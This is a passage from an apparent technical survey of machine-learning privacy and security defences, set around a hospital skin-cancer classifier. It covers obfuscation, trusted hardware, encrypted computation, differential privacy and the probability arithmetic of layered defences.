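The images x₁ to xₖ include private ones and may include public ones, with pixel values centred on zero. The weights λ add up to 1, s is a random list of +1s and −1s, and ∘ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The results look like coloured static, and each pass through the training data uses new blends and new signs.

Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, broke InstaHide with an attack in three stages.

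1. **Removing the signs.** They took the absolute value of every pixel. This gives the same result whether or not InstaHide flipped the sign, so the flipping added no protection of its own.
2. **Grouping the encodings.** They trained a neural network to judge whether two encodings had an original image in common, then used its judgements to group the encodings.
3. **Solving for the originals.** They treated each group as a set of noisy equations in the unknown pixels.

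A simplified case shows why the last stage works. If A, B and C are the values of one pixel in three private photographs, and each encoding averages a different pair of photographs, the attacker knows (A + B)/2, (A + C)/2 and (B + C)/2. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives A. In the real attack, public images added noise and the absolute values hid some information, so the attacker needed more encodings.

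InstaHide's designers published a challenge with 5,000 encodings of 100 private images, each encoded 50 times. Carlini, Deng and colleagues recovered nearly identical copies of all 100. They checked their results against the true images, which they obtained separately by exploiting a weakness in the designers' random number generator. Blending more images into each encoding made the attack stronger. An attacker who had the public images could usually recover a private one from a single encoding.

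They also proved limits on encoding in general, including one for methods that encode images separately from labels. If such an encoding preserves enough information to learn many unrelated yes-or-no properties of an image, an attacker can usually tell the encodings of two random images apart. Intuitively, a thousand unrelated properties are enough to identify a photograph, so an encoding useful for learning all of them cannot hide which photograph it came from.

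A second result covers any encoding that leaves the data useful for learning. An attacker can choose two datasets of n records that differ in only one record. Given an encoding of one of the datasets, the attacker can then identify which it is with a probability that exceeds 1/2 by an amount proportional to 1/n. For 100,000 photographs, this advantage could be tiny. The theorem therefore rules out secrecy as strong as that of encryption, but not a weaker limit on leakage like the one DP offers. Adding DP noise to each photograph counts as an encoding under the paper's definition.

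A defence that only delays attackers is poorly suited to encoding data. If the hospitals publish encodings of their photographs, they cannot withdraw the encodings when someone finds an attack.

### Hidden gradients

An attacker who has the weights can use gradients to find adversarial examples, so researchers have tried several defences meant to make the gradients useless. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed that attackers can usually get around these defences.

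One way to hide a classifier's gradient is to round each pixel before classifying the image. Pixels of 0.43 and 0.44 both become 0.4, so a small change has no effect and the gradient is zero. An attack that follows the gradient then has no direction to follow, but the classifier can still make mistakes. The attacker can round the image when computing the classifier's answer but ignore the rounding when computing the gradient. Since rounding barely changes the image, this gives a good enough direction for the attack.

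Other defences make the gradient unreliable by adding randomness. For example, a classifier might shift each photograph by a few random pixels before classifying it. The attacker can average the gradients over many random shifts and look for a change to the photograph that works for most of them. A third group makes the gradients extremely large or small, typically by repeating a computation many times. The attacker can often replace that computation with a simpler one that has a usable gradient.

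Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. The designers claimed that all nine resisted attackers who had the model's weights, but offered no proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, intentionally or not. The researchers defeated six of these seven completely and the other partially. The remaining two defences trained the classifier on adversarial examples, which changes its answers and not just its gradients.

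They also listed signs that a defence is only hiding gradients. One is that attacks using only queries succeed more often than attacks using the weights, which should not happen if the attacks are well designed. Another is that an attack fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image. Without a limit, an attacker could turn a photograph of a melanoma into one of a harmless mole, so a failure shows that the attack is broken. Choquette-Choo and colleagues compare confidence masking to hidden gradients because both interfere with the signal an attack uses and leave the underlying weakness in place.

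### Disguised model files

When an app runs a classifier on a phone, the model is usually in its own file inside the app. Anyone can download the app and extract this file. TensorFlow Lite (TFLite), widely used software for running models on phones, doesn't compute gradients. This was meant to hinder attackers, but they can convert the file to a format that supports them.

*ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that disguises TFLite files in five ways. The tool also builds a matching version of the TFLite software, so the app can still run the disguised model and produce the same answers. The table, which draws on later work by Zhou, Chen and colleagues, describes the five techniques and how an attacker can undo each one by watching the app run.

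| Technique | Change to the model file | How an attacker can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | Layers get random names in place of names like "Conv2D" | Infer each layer's type from its inputs, outputs and weights |
| Parameter encapsulation | The weights move from the model file into compiled code | Copy the weights when the code loads them into memory |
| Structure obfuscation | The file gives false sizes for each layer's output | Measure the data that actually passes between layers |
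| Shortcut injection | The file lists connections that the app ignores | Remove each connection and check whether the model still works |
| Extra layer injection | The file contains layers that have no effect on the answer | Make each layer copy its input and check whether the answer changes |

Zhou, Grundy and colleagues tested their obfuscation tool on ten models, including a skin-cancer classifier taken from a real app. Three conversion programs could each convert at least nine of the ten models without obfuscation, but none with it. A tool that searches the internet for a similar public model found one for eight of the models without obfuscation and for none after the researchers applied all five techniques. The obfuscated models took about 1% longer to run and used about 20% more memory. The skin-cancer app would grow by 15 megabytes.

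They also tried three standard gradient attacks, all of which failed because the attack software could not read the file. The classifier itself had not become harder to fool. The researchers acknowledge that their tool doesn't stop query-based attacks. They say an attacker would have to either reverse-engineer the compiled code, which would take considerable manual work, or steal a file from the developer's computer that records the tool's random choices.

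A year later, Zhou, Chen and colleagues, a team that included some of the same researchers, automated most of that work with a program called DLModelExplorer. It relies on the app having to use the real weights to get the right answer. The program finds the function that runs each layer, inserts code to copy the weights as they enter memory, and tests which layers affect the result. On the same ten models, it recovered 98.76% of the sets of weights and correctly separated real layers from fake ones 99.89% of the time. Each model took between 5 and 20 minutes, so r, as used above, had fallen to minutes.

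### Coupled layers

Zhou, Chen and colleagues then proposed a defence in which the app never restores the original weights. Their tool, DynaMO, changes the weights in one layer and makes a compensating change in a later layer.

The simplest example is a network with two linear layers. The first computes h = W₁x + b₁, and the second computes y = W₂h + b₂. Here W₁ and W₂ are weights, and b₁ and b₂ are constants called biases. DynaMO picks a number α, multiplies W₁ and b₁ by α, and divides W₂ by α. The output becomes

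(1/α)W₂(αW₁x + αb₁) + b₂ = W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = y.

With W₁ = 2, b₁ = 1, W₂ = 3, b₂ = 4 and an input of 5, the first layer gives 11 and the second gives 37. If α is 0.5, the file stores W₁ as 1, b₁ as 0.5 and W₂ as 6. The first layer then gives 5.5, and the second still gives 6 × 5.5 + 4 = 37. An attacker who watches the app run sees neither the original weights nor the original intermediate result. The second bias has to stay at 4. If it were also divided by α, as the paper's informal explanation of the method suggests, the output would be 41.

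Most networks have non-linear steps between layers. A common one replaces negative numbers with zero and caps large ones at 6. Suppose a number reaching this step should be 10, so the correct result is 6. If α is 0.5, the number arrives as 5 and passes through unchanged, and dividing by α then gives 10 instead of 6. DynaMO therefore applies the cap again after reversing the scaling, which gives the correct result for any α between 0 and 1. DynaMO also uses its extra layers to reverse some of the scaling, so disabling them changes the answer and an attacker can no longer tell that they are fake.

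Against DynaMO, DLModelExplorer recovered only 52.52% of the sets of weights and recognised almost none of the extra layers. The average running time on a phone rose from 73.9 to 74.8 seconds per 1,000 inputs.

These results probably overstate the protection. The researchers counted an extraction as successful only if the recovered weights were within 0.0001 of the originals, but a rival firm doesn't need the originals. If it copies every layer, including the extra ones, the scaled weights give the same diagnoses and the same gradients for making adversarial examples. In the two-layer network, the effect of a small change in x on y is W₂W₁ before scaling and (1/α)W₂ · αW₁ = W₂W₁ afterwards. DLModelExplorer correctly identified the type of only 57.60% of DynaMO's layers, so copying a model would take more work than before, but it might not require recovering the hidden α.

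The researchers did not test an attack adapted to DynaMO. They say the scaling is hard to detect unless the attacker knows the original weights, but in some cases the attacker would know them. If the hospitals took a public image model and trained only its final layer on their photographs, the earlier layers would be public. An attacker could then find the total scaling of one of those layers by dividing a stored weight by the matching public weight. Even without a public model, the attacker would still have the ratios between the weights in a layer, because scaling does not change them.

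### Masking weights outside a trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment (TEE) could hide the weights on a phone, but it has little memory and is much slower than the phone's graphics processor, which the owner can inspect. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how designers try to combine the TEE's security with the graphics processor's speed.

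Most of a network's work consists of multiplying inputs X by weights W. The TEE gives the graphics processor a masked version of the weights, W̃. The processor computes XW̃ and returns the result, and the TEE converts it into XW. One method adds a random matrix R, so that W̃ = W + R. The TEE then recovers the right answer by subtraction:

XW̃ − XR = XW.

If every entry of R is random, the mask hides W well, but the TEE has to compute XR itself. That takes as much work as computing XW, so using the graphics processor saves the TEE no work.

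Designers therefore choose masks that the TEE can remove with little computation. They can build R from two narrow matrices, R = ABᵀ, so that the TEE can compute (XA)Bᵀ. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, and A and B have 8 columns each, removing the mask takes 65,536 multiplications for each row of X, compared with 16.8 million for the original calculation. Designers can also make most entries of R zero.

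The TEE can also rearrange the columns of W or multiply each one by a different number. Suppose X is the row (1, 2) and the columns of W are (3, 0) and (1, 2), so that XW is (3, 5). If the TEE multiplies the columns by 2 and 5, the processor receives (6, 0) and (5, 10) and returns (6, 25). The TEE then divides these entries by 2 and 5 to get (3, 5).

This arrangement is better than DynaMO's in one respect, because the mask is a real secret kept in hardware the attacker cannot read. The TEE can also change the mask regularly. But the masks that require little enough computation to be practical leave patterns in the weights. For example, multiplying the column (1, 2) by 5 makes it longer without changing its direction. An attacker who knows which public model the developer started from can look for matching directions, and Zhou, Li and colleagues found that even combinations of the usual masks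 leave enough information to build a good surrogate. Masking the weights also does not hide the inputs from the processor, so a patient's photograph would need separate protection.

### A different model for each user

Two reviews from 2026 suggest that protection for models on devices has developed unevenly. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works published between 2019 and 2025. About a quarter of the attack papers concerned theft of intellectual property, compared with half of the defence papers. About a third of the attack papers concerned adversarial examples, but none of the defence papers did. Huang and colleagues describe existing defences as partial, with drawbacks in security, speed or ease of use. They add that many published attacks assume conditions that may be uncommon in real apps, so the danger may be smaller than the number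 of attacks suggests.

Adversarial examples are a particular problem when every phone has the same model. A fraudster can reverse-engineer one copy of the hospitals' app, find a change to a photograph that makes the classifier miss a melanoma, and use that change against every clinic. ModelObfuscator and DynaMO would not prevent this, because they are designed to keep the classifier's outputs the same.

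Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, propose giving each user a differently obfuscated model. Their method, VeilNN, adds, splits and merges layers to change the structure, and slightly alters the weights to change the answers. To alter the weights, it writes each table of weights as W = UΣVᵀ, a standard decomposition in which the numbers in Σ measure how strongly the layer responds to different patterns in its input, and adds different random noise to Σ for each user.

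VeilNN blocked an average of 49.19% of attacks prepared on one user's model and tried on another's, ranging from 43.74% to 57.71% across five kinds of attack. In a separate comparison, the share blocked fell from 56.92% to 35.29% as the permitted changes to the images grew. Retraining the model separately for each user blocked between 29.83% and 44.29% in that comparison and would cost much more. VeilNN reduced accuracy by an average of 3.29% at the recommended settings.

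The paper's mathematical argument explains little of this improvement, so the evidence for VeilNN is experimental. The argument bounds an attack's success on a second model by a constant times cos θ, where θ is the angle between the most damaging image changes for the two models. It assumes that the noise is small compared with the numbers in Σ. If the noise is at most 10% of each number, cos θ cannot fall below 0.98, so the bound falls by at most 2%.

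An attacker with the original, unobfuscated model succeeded 80.03% of the time. The hospitals would need to guard that model, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might reconstruct it by comparing many users' versions. If the random changes average out to zero and the attacker can line up the weights, averaging 100 versions would reduce the noise to about a tenth. VeilNN changes the layers partly to make this harder. A fraudster with several phones could instead search for one image change that fools all of their models. The reported success rates are for attacks prepared on one model at a time.

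### The limit on ideal obfuscation

Cryptographers define an ideal obfuscator as one that makes reading a program no more useful than running it. Formally, take any efficient attacker A who reads the obfuscated program O(P) and answers a yes-or-no question about it. There must be an efficient simulator S that can only send queries to P but gives each answer with almost the same probability:

|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P = 1]| is negligible.

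Even this would leave the attacker with black-box access, and nothing on a phone would reliably limit the number of queries. Zhou, Chen and colleagues measured about 46 milliseconds per photograph for an obfuscated skin-cancer classifier on a phone. At that speed, the 2,500 label-only queries needed to test one applicant would take about two minutes, and a rival could collect 100,000 answers for training a surrogate in 77 minutes.

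If the app shows scores, an attacker could estimate the gradient without the weights by raising and lowering each colour value in turn and watching the scores change. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so this would take 301,056 queries, or just under four hours. More efficient methods need far fewer queries. Ideal obfuscation would therefore hide the weights but would not prevent membership inference, imitation or adversarial examples.

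Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, proved that no obfuscator can achieve this ideal for every program. Their argument uses two programs that share two long random secrets, a and b. The first, C, returns b if its input is a, and 0 otherwise. The second, D, takes a program as input, runs it on a, and returns 1 if the result is b.

Someone who can only send queries to C will almost certainly never guess a, so C will appear to always return 0. They also can't give C to D, because they don't have its code. But someone who has an obfuscated copy of C can give it to D, which returns 1. This works however well the obfuscator has disguised C, because the copy must still return b when its input is a. Someone with the obfuscated code can therefore learn a fact about C that they couldn't learn from queries alone. The full proof combines C and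 D into a single program.

These programs are artificial, and the theorem leaves open whether a particular image classifier could be ideally obfuscated. But it does mean that no general-purpose tool can guarantee ideal protection for every program.

The same paper proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two programs of the same size always give the same answers, nobody can tell which one an obfuscated program came from. For a network with coupled layers, this would hide the choice of α. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, showed how to achieve it under assumptions that cryptographers consider reasonable. However, the known constructions are far too slow to run an image classifier on a phone.

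## Why no single defence covers every attack

Even a perfect obfuscator would leave the hospitals' classifier open to attack by anyone who can query it. Access control and differential privacy (DP) also have gaps, so none of the three should be relied on alone.

1. Different attacks exploit different things. Membership inference and data reconstruction exploit the trace that a record leaves in the model. Model extraction exploits the model's function or its stored weights. Adversarial examples exploit the model's errors near an input.
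2. Every known defence limits only some of these.
3. A deployed model has to give useful answers to somebody, so its owner cannot withhold everything.

If the premises are true, hospitals that face all four attacks need more than one defence or have to accept some of the risk.

A diagnostic model can give useful answers while differential privacy limits what they reveal about any one patient. Model extraction is harder to prevent, because the correct diagnoses that clinics want are also what a rival needs to train a surrogate model.

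However, a model can give useful answers without exposing its exact weights. A reply of "melanoma" or "harmless" carries at most one bit of information, and a 100-megabyte model file contains 800 million bits. If the attacker could not guess any of the file in advance, reconstructing it would take at least 800 million replies, or 91 years at 1,000 queries an hour. Building a surrogate that diagnoses about as well might take far fewer replies.

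### Coverage before and after the weights leak

In the table, "bounded" means there is a proven limit on the success of every attacker with the access shown in that row. "Made costlier" means the attack takes more queries, time or skill. The DP column assumes a small ε, a correct implementation and the patient as the unit of privacy. In the rows marked "weights", the attacker already has the model file, so access control over the file has failed.

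| Attack | Attacker has | Access control | Differential privacy | Obfuscation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Queries | Made costlier: fewer queries per account | Bounded: by ε and δ | Made costlier: altered scores force label-only attacks |
| Membership inference | Weights | Not addressed: no limit on offline queries | Bounded: same limit | Not addressed: the file still runs and produces scores |
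| Data reconstruction | Queries | Made costlier: fewer answers to work from | Bounded: unless the secret is easy to guess | Made costlier: answers contain less detail |
| Data reconstruction | Weights | Not addressed: the attacker has the file | Bounded: same limit | Made costlier: the attacker must recover the real weights |
| Model extraction | Queries | Made costlier: query limits, no scores | Not addressed: covers records, not the function | Made costlier: altered scores teach a surrogate less |
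| Model extraction | Weights | Not addressed: the attacker has a copy | Not addressed: same reason | Made costlier: reusing the weights takes extra work |
| Adversarial examples | Queries | Made costlier: slower search | Not addressed: covers changes to training data, not inputs | Made costlier: altered scores mislead the search |
| Adversarial examples | Weights | Not addressed: unlimited offline search | Not addressed: same reason | Made costlier: the attacker must work around hidden gradients |

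A defence that only makes an attack harder can have very little effect. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods can find an adversarial example with typically fewer than 1,000 queries. A limit of 1,000 queries an hour would therefore delay a fraudster by about an hour.

No entry for model extraction or adversarial examples is "bounded", so even if the hospitals used all three kinds of defence, they would have no proof of protection against either attack.

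Other defences do offer a proof against some adversarial examples. In randomised smoothing, which Vassilev and colleagues count among the few defences that have held up, the classifier labels many noisy copies of a photograph and returns the most common answer. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, the noise has standard deviation s, and a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability p. No change to the photograph shorter than

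s · Φ⁻¹(p)

can then alter the answer. (Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ used earlier for privacy audits.) With s = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the limit is 0.32. Spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a photograph, this allows a change of about 0.0008 in each, a fifth of the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. A fraudster who puts a sticker next to the mole would easily exceed it. Smoothing also does not prevent membership inference or model extraction.

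### Computing on encrypted photographs

A complete defence would also have to protect the photographs that clinics send for diagnosis, which the table does not cover. Homomorphic encryption does this by letting a server compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Given encrypted versions of 5 and 7, for example, the server can produce encrypted versions of their sum, 12, and their product, 35, without learning any of these numbers. A clinic would encrypt a photograph, the server would run the classifier on the encrypted photograph, and only the clinic could decrypt the diagnosis.

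The encryption scheme developers commonly use for neural networks can add, multiply and rearrange encrypted numbers, but cannot directly compute steps such as division. Developers replace these steps with polynomials that are accurate only within a chosen range. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, explain that a wider range requires a polynomial of higher degree, which takes more computation. They add safety margins and checks because an unusual input could produce a number outside the range.

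Fan and colleagues took 366 seconds to run a 128-token input through an encrypted version of Llama 3 8B, a Meta language model with eight billion weights, on one H100 data-centre graphics processor. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight for an input of the same length, using a different encrypted version of the model. The *TurboFHE* times cover reading the input but not writing a reply.

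Smaller models are much faster. You et al. ran BERT-Base, an older language model, in 15 seconds on one H100 GPU. On one A100, an earlier GPU, it took 24.6 seconds, compared with 602 seconds reported for a previous system. Claims of large speed-ups need some care, though. The comparisons in *Cachemir* (2026), for example, use calculated rather than measured times for the earlier systems.

If the hospitals' classifier needed about as much computation as BERT-Base, one H100 could process 240 photographs an hour under homomorphic encryption. That might be fast enough for diagnoses that are not urgent, so speed may not be the main objection to using it here.

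Encryption hides the photograph from the server, but whoever requests a diagnosis still sees it. An insurer with an account would decrypt nearly the same probabilities as without encryption and could use them for membership inference. A rival could train a surrogate model on them. Fan and colleagues also leave the weights unencrypted on the server and assume that the server follows the protocol, so their design would not stop a thief from copying the weights or a hacked server from returning false diagnoses.

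### Splitting the computation between servers

Secure multi-party computation divides the data between several parties so that none of them sees all of it. To hide a pixel value of 5, a clinic could send the random number 83 to one hospital's server and −78 to another's, so that the two shares add up to 5. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number, which makes each share on its own look completely random.

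Each server can add its own shares without contacting the other, but multiplying two secret numbers requires communication. *SecureRouter* (2026) describes the standard method. To multiply x and y, the servers start with shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, c. They reveal u = x − a and v = y − b, which give nothing away because a and b are random, and then compute shares of

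xy = c + u·b + v·a + u·v.

If x = 5, y = 7, a = 2 and b = 3, then c = 6, u = 3 and v = 4, and the result is 6 + 9 + 8 + 12 = 35.

A neural network needs many such exchanges, so it runs more slowly when the servers are far apart. In *Private Vertical Federated Inference for Time-Series* (2026), increasing the round-trip time for a message from 1 to 40 milliseconds raised the secure computation's share of the running time from about 60% to 95%. Adding parties also slows the computation, even without network delays. In one group of tests in *Federated Inference* (2026), the shortest running time rose from 72 milliseconds with two parties to 158 with four. In a slower group, it rose from 466 to 1,811 milliseconds.

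Combining the two kinds of encrypted computation can reduce running time. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) ran BERT-Base 1.9 to 3.5 times faster this way than with homomorphic encryption alone.

The hospitals could split the classifier's weights, as well as the photographs, into shares on different servers. A thief would then have to break into more than one server, instead of a single machine holding unencrypted weights. However, Fan and colleagues point out that multi-party systems rely on assumptions such as the parties not colluding. Two hospitals that pooled their shares could recover both the photographs and the weights. The clinics would still receive ordinary diagnoses, so attacks that use only those diagnoses would still work.

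### Running everything inside a TEE

A trusted execution environment (TEE) could hide both the weights and the photographs from the phone's owner. But even a perfect TEE, like an ideal obfuscator, would let an attacker who holds the phone query the classifier, so attacks that use only its answers would remain possible. The hospitals would also have to fit the classifier into the TEE's small memory and accept slower diagnoses.

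Tsiatsikas and colleagues say that the isolation provided by a trusted execution environment (TEE) makes attacks harder, but that numerous studies have found ways around it. An attacker may be able to use side channels, such as the timing of a computation or the electromagnetic signals it produces. Vassilev and colleagues cite Batina and colleagues, who recovered simple neural networks from electromagnetic signals. They also cite Rakin and colleagues, who extracted information about more complex image networks with Rowhammer, a technique that disturbs stored data by repeatedly accessing nearby memory. Whether either attack would work against a particular TEE depends on its hardware.

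### Using a very small ε

The hospitals can make the limit on membership inference almost as strict as they like by reducing ε. At ε = 0.1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, an insurer could identify at most about 1.1% of real patients, which is hardly better than guessing.

A small enough ε would make the classifier useless. Ignoring δ, with 100,000 training photographs and ε = 0.000001, removing all the photographs one at a time could change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.1. If training on no photographs produced an accurate classifier in 1% of runs, training on all of them would do so in at most about 1.1%.

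Less extreme values of ε can still allow useful results from large datasets, but the noise can hide small groups. A trusted curator who publishes a patient count at ε = 0.01 would typically add noise with a standard deviation of about 141. That noise barely affects a count of 100,000 but overwhelms a count of 50 patients with a rare condition.

Developers often choose a large ε instead. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of the 2020 US census release, which used ε = 19.61. The factor e^ε is then about 330 million.

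No choice of ε would protect the clinics' photographs or stop a rival from imitating a useful classifier. Vassilev and colleagues also report that DP has performed poorly against property inference, in which an attacker learns a fact about the training data as a whole. For example, a rival might estimate the share of the hospitals' photographs that show dark skin. That figure could be commercially sensitive even if it reveals nothing about a particular patient.

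### Refusing all outside access

If the hospitals let only their own doctors use the classifier, an outside rival could not collect its answers, and an insurer would need to break in or find an accomplice. But the hospitals would still have to trust their own staff, and clinics elsewhere would not get the diagnoses that the service was meant to provide.

Refusing a fraudster access to the hospitals' classifier would not prevent adversarial examples, because the fraudster can get an altered photograph to it through a doctor. The fraudster could prepare the photograph using other models, without querying the hospitals' classifier. Vassilev and colleagues note that several researchers have prepared attacks this way.

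Some real attackers use methods much simpler than calculating gradients. Vassilev and colleagues report that Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring the images. In another case, US prosecutors said that a man had used wigs to fool a face recognition service in a $2.5 million benefits fraud.

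### NIST's account of the limits

When NIST announced an earlier edition of its taxonomy, it warned that developers have "no foolproof defense" against attempts to make AI systems malfunction. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers lack theoretically secure algorithms for many machine learning tasks, and they call the design of mitigations "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process".

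Researchers have repeatedly defeated defences against adversarial examples. Vassilev and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner, who got past ten detection methods, and later work by Tramèr and others that defeated 13 defences. They also cite Tramèr's proof that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly. The hospitals therefore cannot expect to avoid the problem by adding a filter that rejects suspicious photographs.

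Improving one property of a model can also damage another. Training on adversarial examples usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs, and may make it less fair. If the hospitals compress the classifier for phones by storing its weights with fewer digits, the rounding errors can make it easier to fool. Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring these properties together, but say that published results often can't be compared because there aren't enough reliable benchmarks.

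Imperfect defences can still be useful. Testing a model against known attacks, for example, can make a successful attack too difficult for many attackers. The taxonomy deliberately does not cover how an organisation should decide which risks to accept, though that decision affects how many defences the organisation needs.

### Systems with one serious threat

Many systems do not face all four attacks. For example, a hospital might publish a risk model for anyone to download. Nobody needs to steal it, and if the hospital uses it only for research, nobody gains much by fooling it. The main remaining danger is that the model reveals something about the hospital's patients, and DP with a small ε may be enough to protect them.

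The same reasoning applies when one of several threats is much more serious than the others. If a model has a 5% chance of being stolen in a year and the theft would cost its owner $2 million, the expected loss is $100,000. If fraud with adversarial examples has a 1% chance and would cost $50,000, the expected loss is $500, so spending $10,000 a year to prevent it would make little sense.

A system may not need every defence, but an attacker may have several routes to the same information. An insurer who wants to know whether an applicant was a patient at a hospital could attack the hospital's classifier, copy the training photographs from a disk or bribe an engineer. Differential privacy limits only what the insurer learns from the classifier, so even a hospital that publishes its model has to control access to its training records.

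There may also be no strong defence against the main threat. *A Comparative Analysis of Defense Mechanisms Against Model Inversion Attacks* (Vijayan, Gururajan and Chan, 2025) tested five defences against one attack, which used a model's answers to infer sensitive facts such as income or religion. At best, the defences stopped about half of the attempts without making the models much less useful.

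That figure may overstate the privacy risk, because some of the successful guesses probably relied on general patterns and not on any one person's record. Vijayan and colleagues tested small models on tables of survey and financial data, so the result may not apply to deep networks.

The objection does not help the hospitals as long as they provide diagnoses to outside clinics and want to keep the classifier's commercial value. They need to protect their patients, a model that rivals want and the sensitive photographs that users send. If they gave the classifier away, they would no longer need to prevent its theft, but they would still need to protect the training records and consider who might profit from a wrong diagnosis.

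## The arguments for layering and the conditions they need

The hospitals need several defences because no single one covers all the threats they face. It does not follow that two defences against the same threat are better than one, or that a third would add as much as the second. People have made at least five arguments for layering, each with its own premises.

| Argument | Claim | Premises |
|---|---|---|
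| Coverage | Different layers stop different attacks | Every serious attack meets a layer that works against it, and the attacker has no unguarded way to the same goal |
| Redundancy | An attacker has to beat several layers | The layers are on the same route and seldom fail against the same attacks |
| Cost | Each layer adds to the attacker's work | Beating one layer does not help with the next, and no other route is cheaper |
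| Time | Delay gives the defender a chance to notice | Someone is watching, can respond in time, and can still prevent the harm |
| Proven floor | One layer's guarantee survives the failure of the others | The guarantee covers this attack, is strict enough to matter, and its own conditions hold |

### Different layers for different attacks

Differential privacy (DP) with a small ε limits what the insurer can learn about a patient, and query limits slow down the rival who wants a surrogate model, but neither can replace the other. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, makes the same point about protections at different stages of such a system. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) favours combining AI safety techniques because no single one guarantees enough safety.

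Coverage does not require the layers to fail independently, because no two of them have to stop the same attack. The weaker premise is that an attacker has no way around them. Suppose that one layer guards each of the insurer's three routes (the classifier, the stored photographs and the engineers), and that each layer fails with probability 0.1, independently of the others. An insurer who tries all three succeeds with probability

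1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

The insurer's chance would be 0.1³, or 0.001, only if it had to beat all three layers in turn. If the hospitals add a phone app and guard it equally well, the insurer's chance rises to 0.344. Guarding every route is still worthwhile, because an insurer with one unguarded route would always succeed.

Backup copies can also give attackers new routes into a system. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, note that spare servers protect a service against fires and hardware faults. But if an attacker who breaks into one server can corrupt the whole set, each extra server is another way in. Similarly, storing the classifier's weights on three servers lets a thief steal them from any of the three.

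### Several layers on one route

Now suppose that the insurer has to get past two layers on the same route, and that each fails with probability p = 0.1. If the failures are independent, both layers fail with probability 0.01. If they have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means no association and 1 means that they always fail together, the probability is

p² + ρ · p(1 − p).

With ρ = 0.5 this gives 0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055, so the second layer roughly halves the insurer's chance instead of reducing it tenfold.

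| Arrangement | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|
| One layer on one route | 0.1 |
| Two layers on one route, independent | 0.01 |
| Two layers on one route, correlation 0.5 | 0.055 |
| One layer on each of three routes | 0.271 |
| Two layers on each of three routes, correlation 0.5 on each route | 0.156 |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that everyone recommends layers without working out how much protection each one adds. The usual calculation multiplies the layers' failure probabilities, which is correct only if the layers fail independently.

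Littlewood and Strigini explain why that is rare even for layers that share no parts. Some attacks are harder to stop than others, and what is hard for one layer is often hard for another. Let θ_A(x) be the probability that layer A misses a particular attack x, and let Q_A be its average over all the attacks that might arrive. Define θ_B and Q_B in the same way for layer B. Even if the layers' misses are independent for each particular attack,

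P(both miss) = Q_A · Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance, cov, is positive if both layers tend to struggle with the same attacks.

Suppose that half of all attacks are crude and half are subtle. Each layer misses 1% of the crude ones and 19% of the subtle ones, or 10% on average. Both layers miss with probability ½(0.01² + 0.19²) = 0.0181, nearly twice the 0.01 obtained by multiplying the averages. If layer B is instead strong against subtle attacks and weak against crude ones, the probability falls to 0.0019, so layers with opposite weaknesses can do better than independent ones.

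An attacker who knows the layers will favour the attacks they are worst at stopping. If both layers struggle with subtle attacks, a subtle attack gets through with probability 0.19², or 0.036. With the complementary pair, the probability is 0.0019 for either kind of attack. Littlewood and Strigini accept that attackers control the mix of attacks, but argue that defenders still need probabilities because they do not know which attack will come next.

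They distinguish three ways of making layers differ. "Separation" keeps the layers apart, such as by running them on different machines. "Forced diversity" makes their designers use different methods. "Tailored diversity" chooses each layer to be especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others. For the hospitals, rounding the scores and adding noise to them are different methods, but label-only membership inference gets past both. DP limits that attack too, so it is a much better layer to combine with either method.

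This also means the two best individual layers may not form the best pair. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring each layer separately for each type of attack. A defender can then average the lower of the two miss rates for each type to get an upper limit on the pair's overall miss rate, even without knowing how the layers' failures are related. For the complementary pair above, this limit is 1%.

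Experiments have often found that supposedly independent safeguards fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a test by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) found that two similar safety filters could share many of their misses, while two unlike ones came close to independence. Yang did not test an adaptive attacker. Littlewood and Strigini add that systems built from several program versions were still much more reliable on average than single versions. Correlation reduces the value of redundancy but does not usually eliminate it, at least when nobody is trying to make the layers fail together.

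### A test with combined image defences

An adaptive attacker tries to make the layers fail together. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether several weak defences against adversarial examples combine into a strong one. They attacked three combinations, assuming the attacker knew the classifier's weights and every detail of the defence.

- **Feature squeezing** classifies an image alongside a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. It rejects the image if the answers differ too much. Reducing the colours is meant to remove small changes to many pixels, and smoothing to remove large changes to a few.
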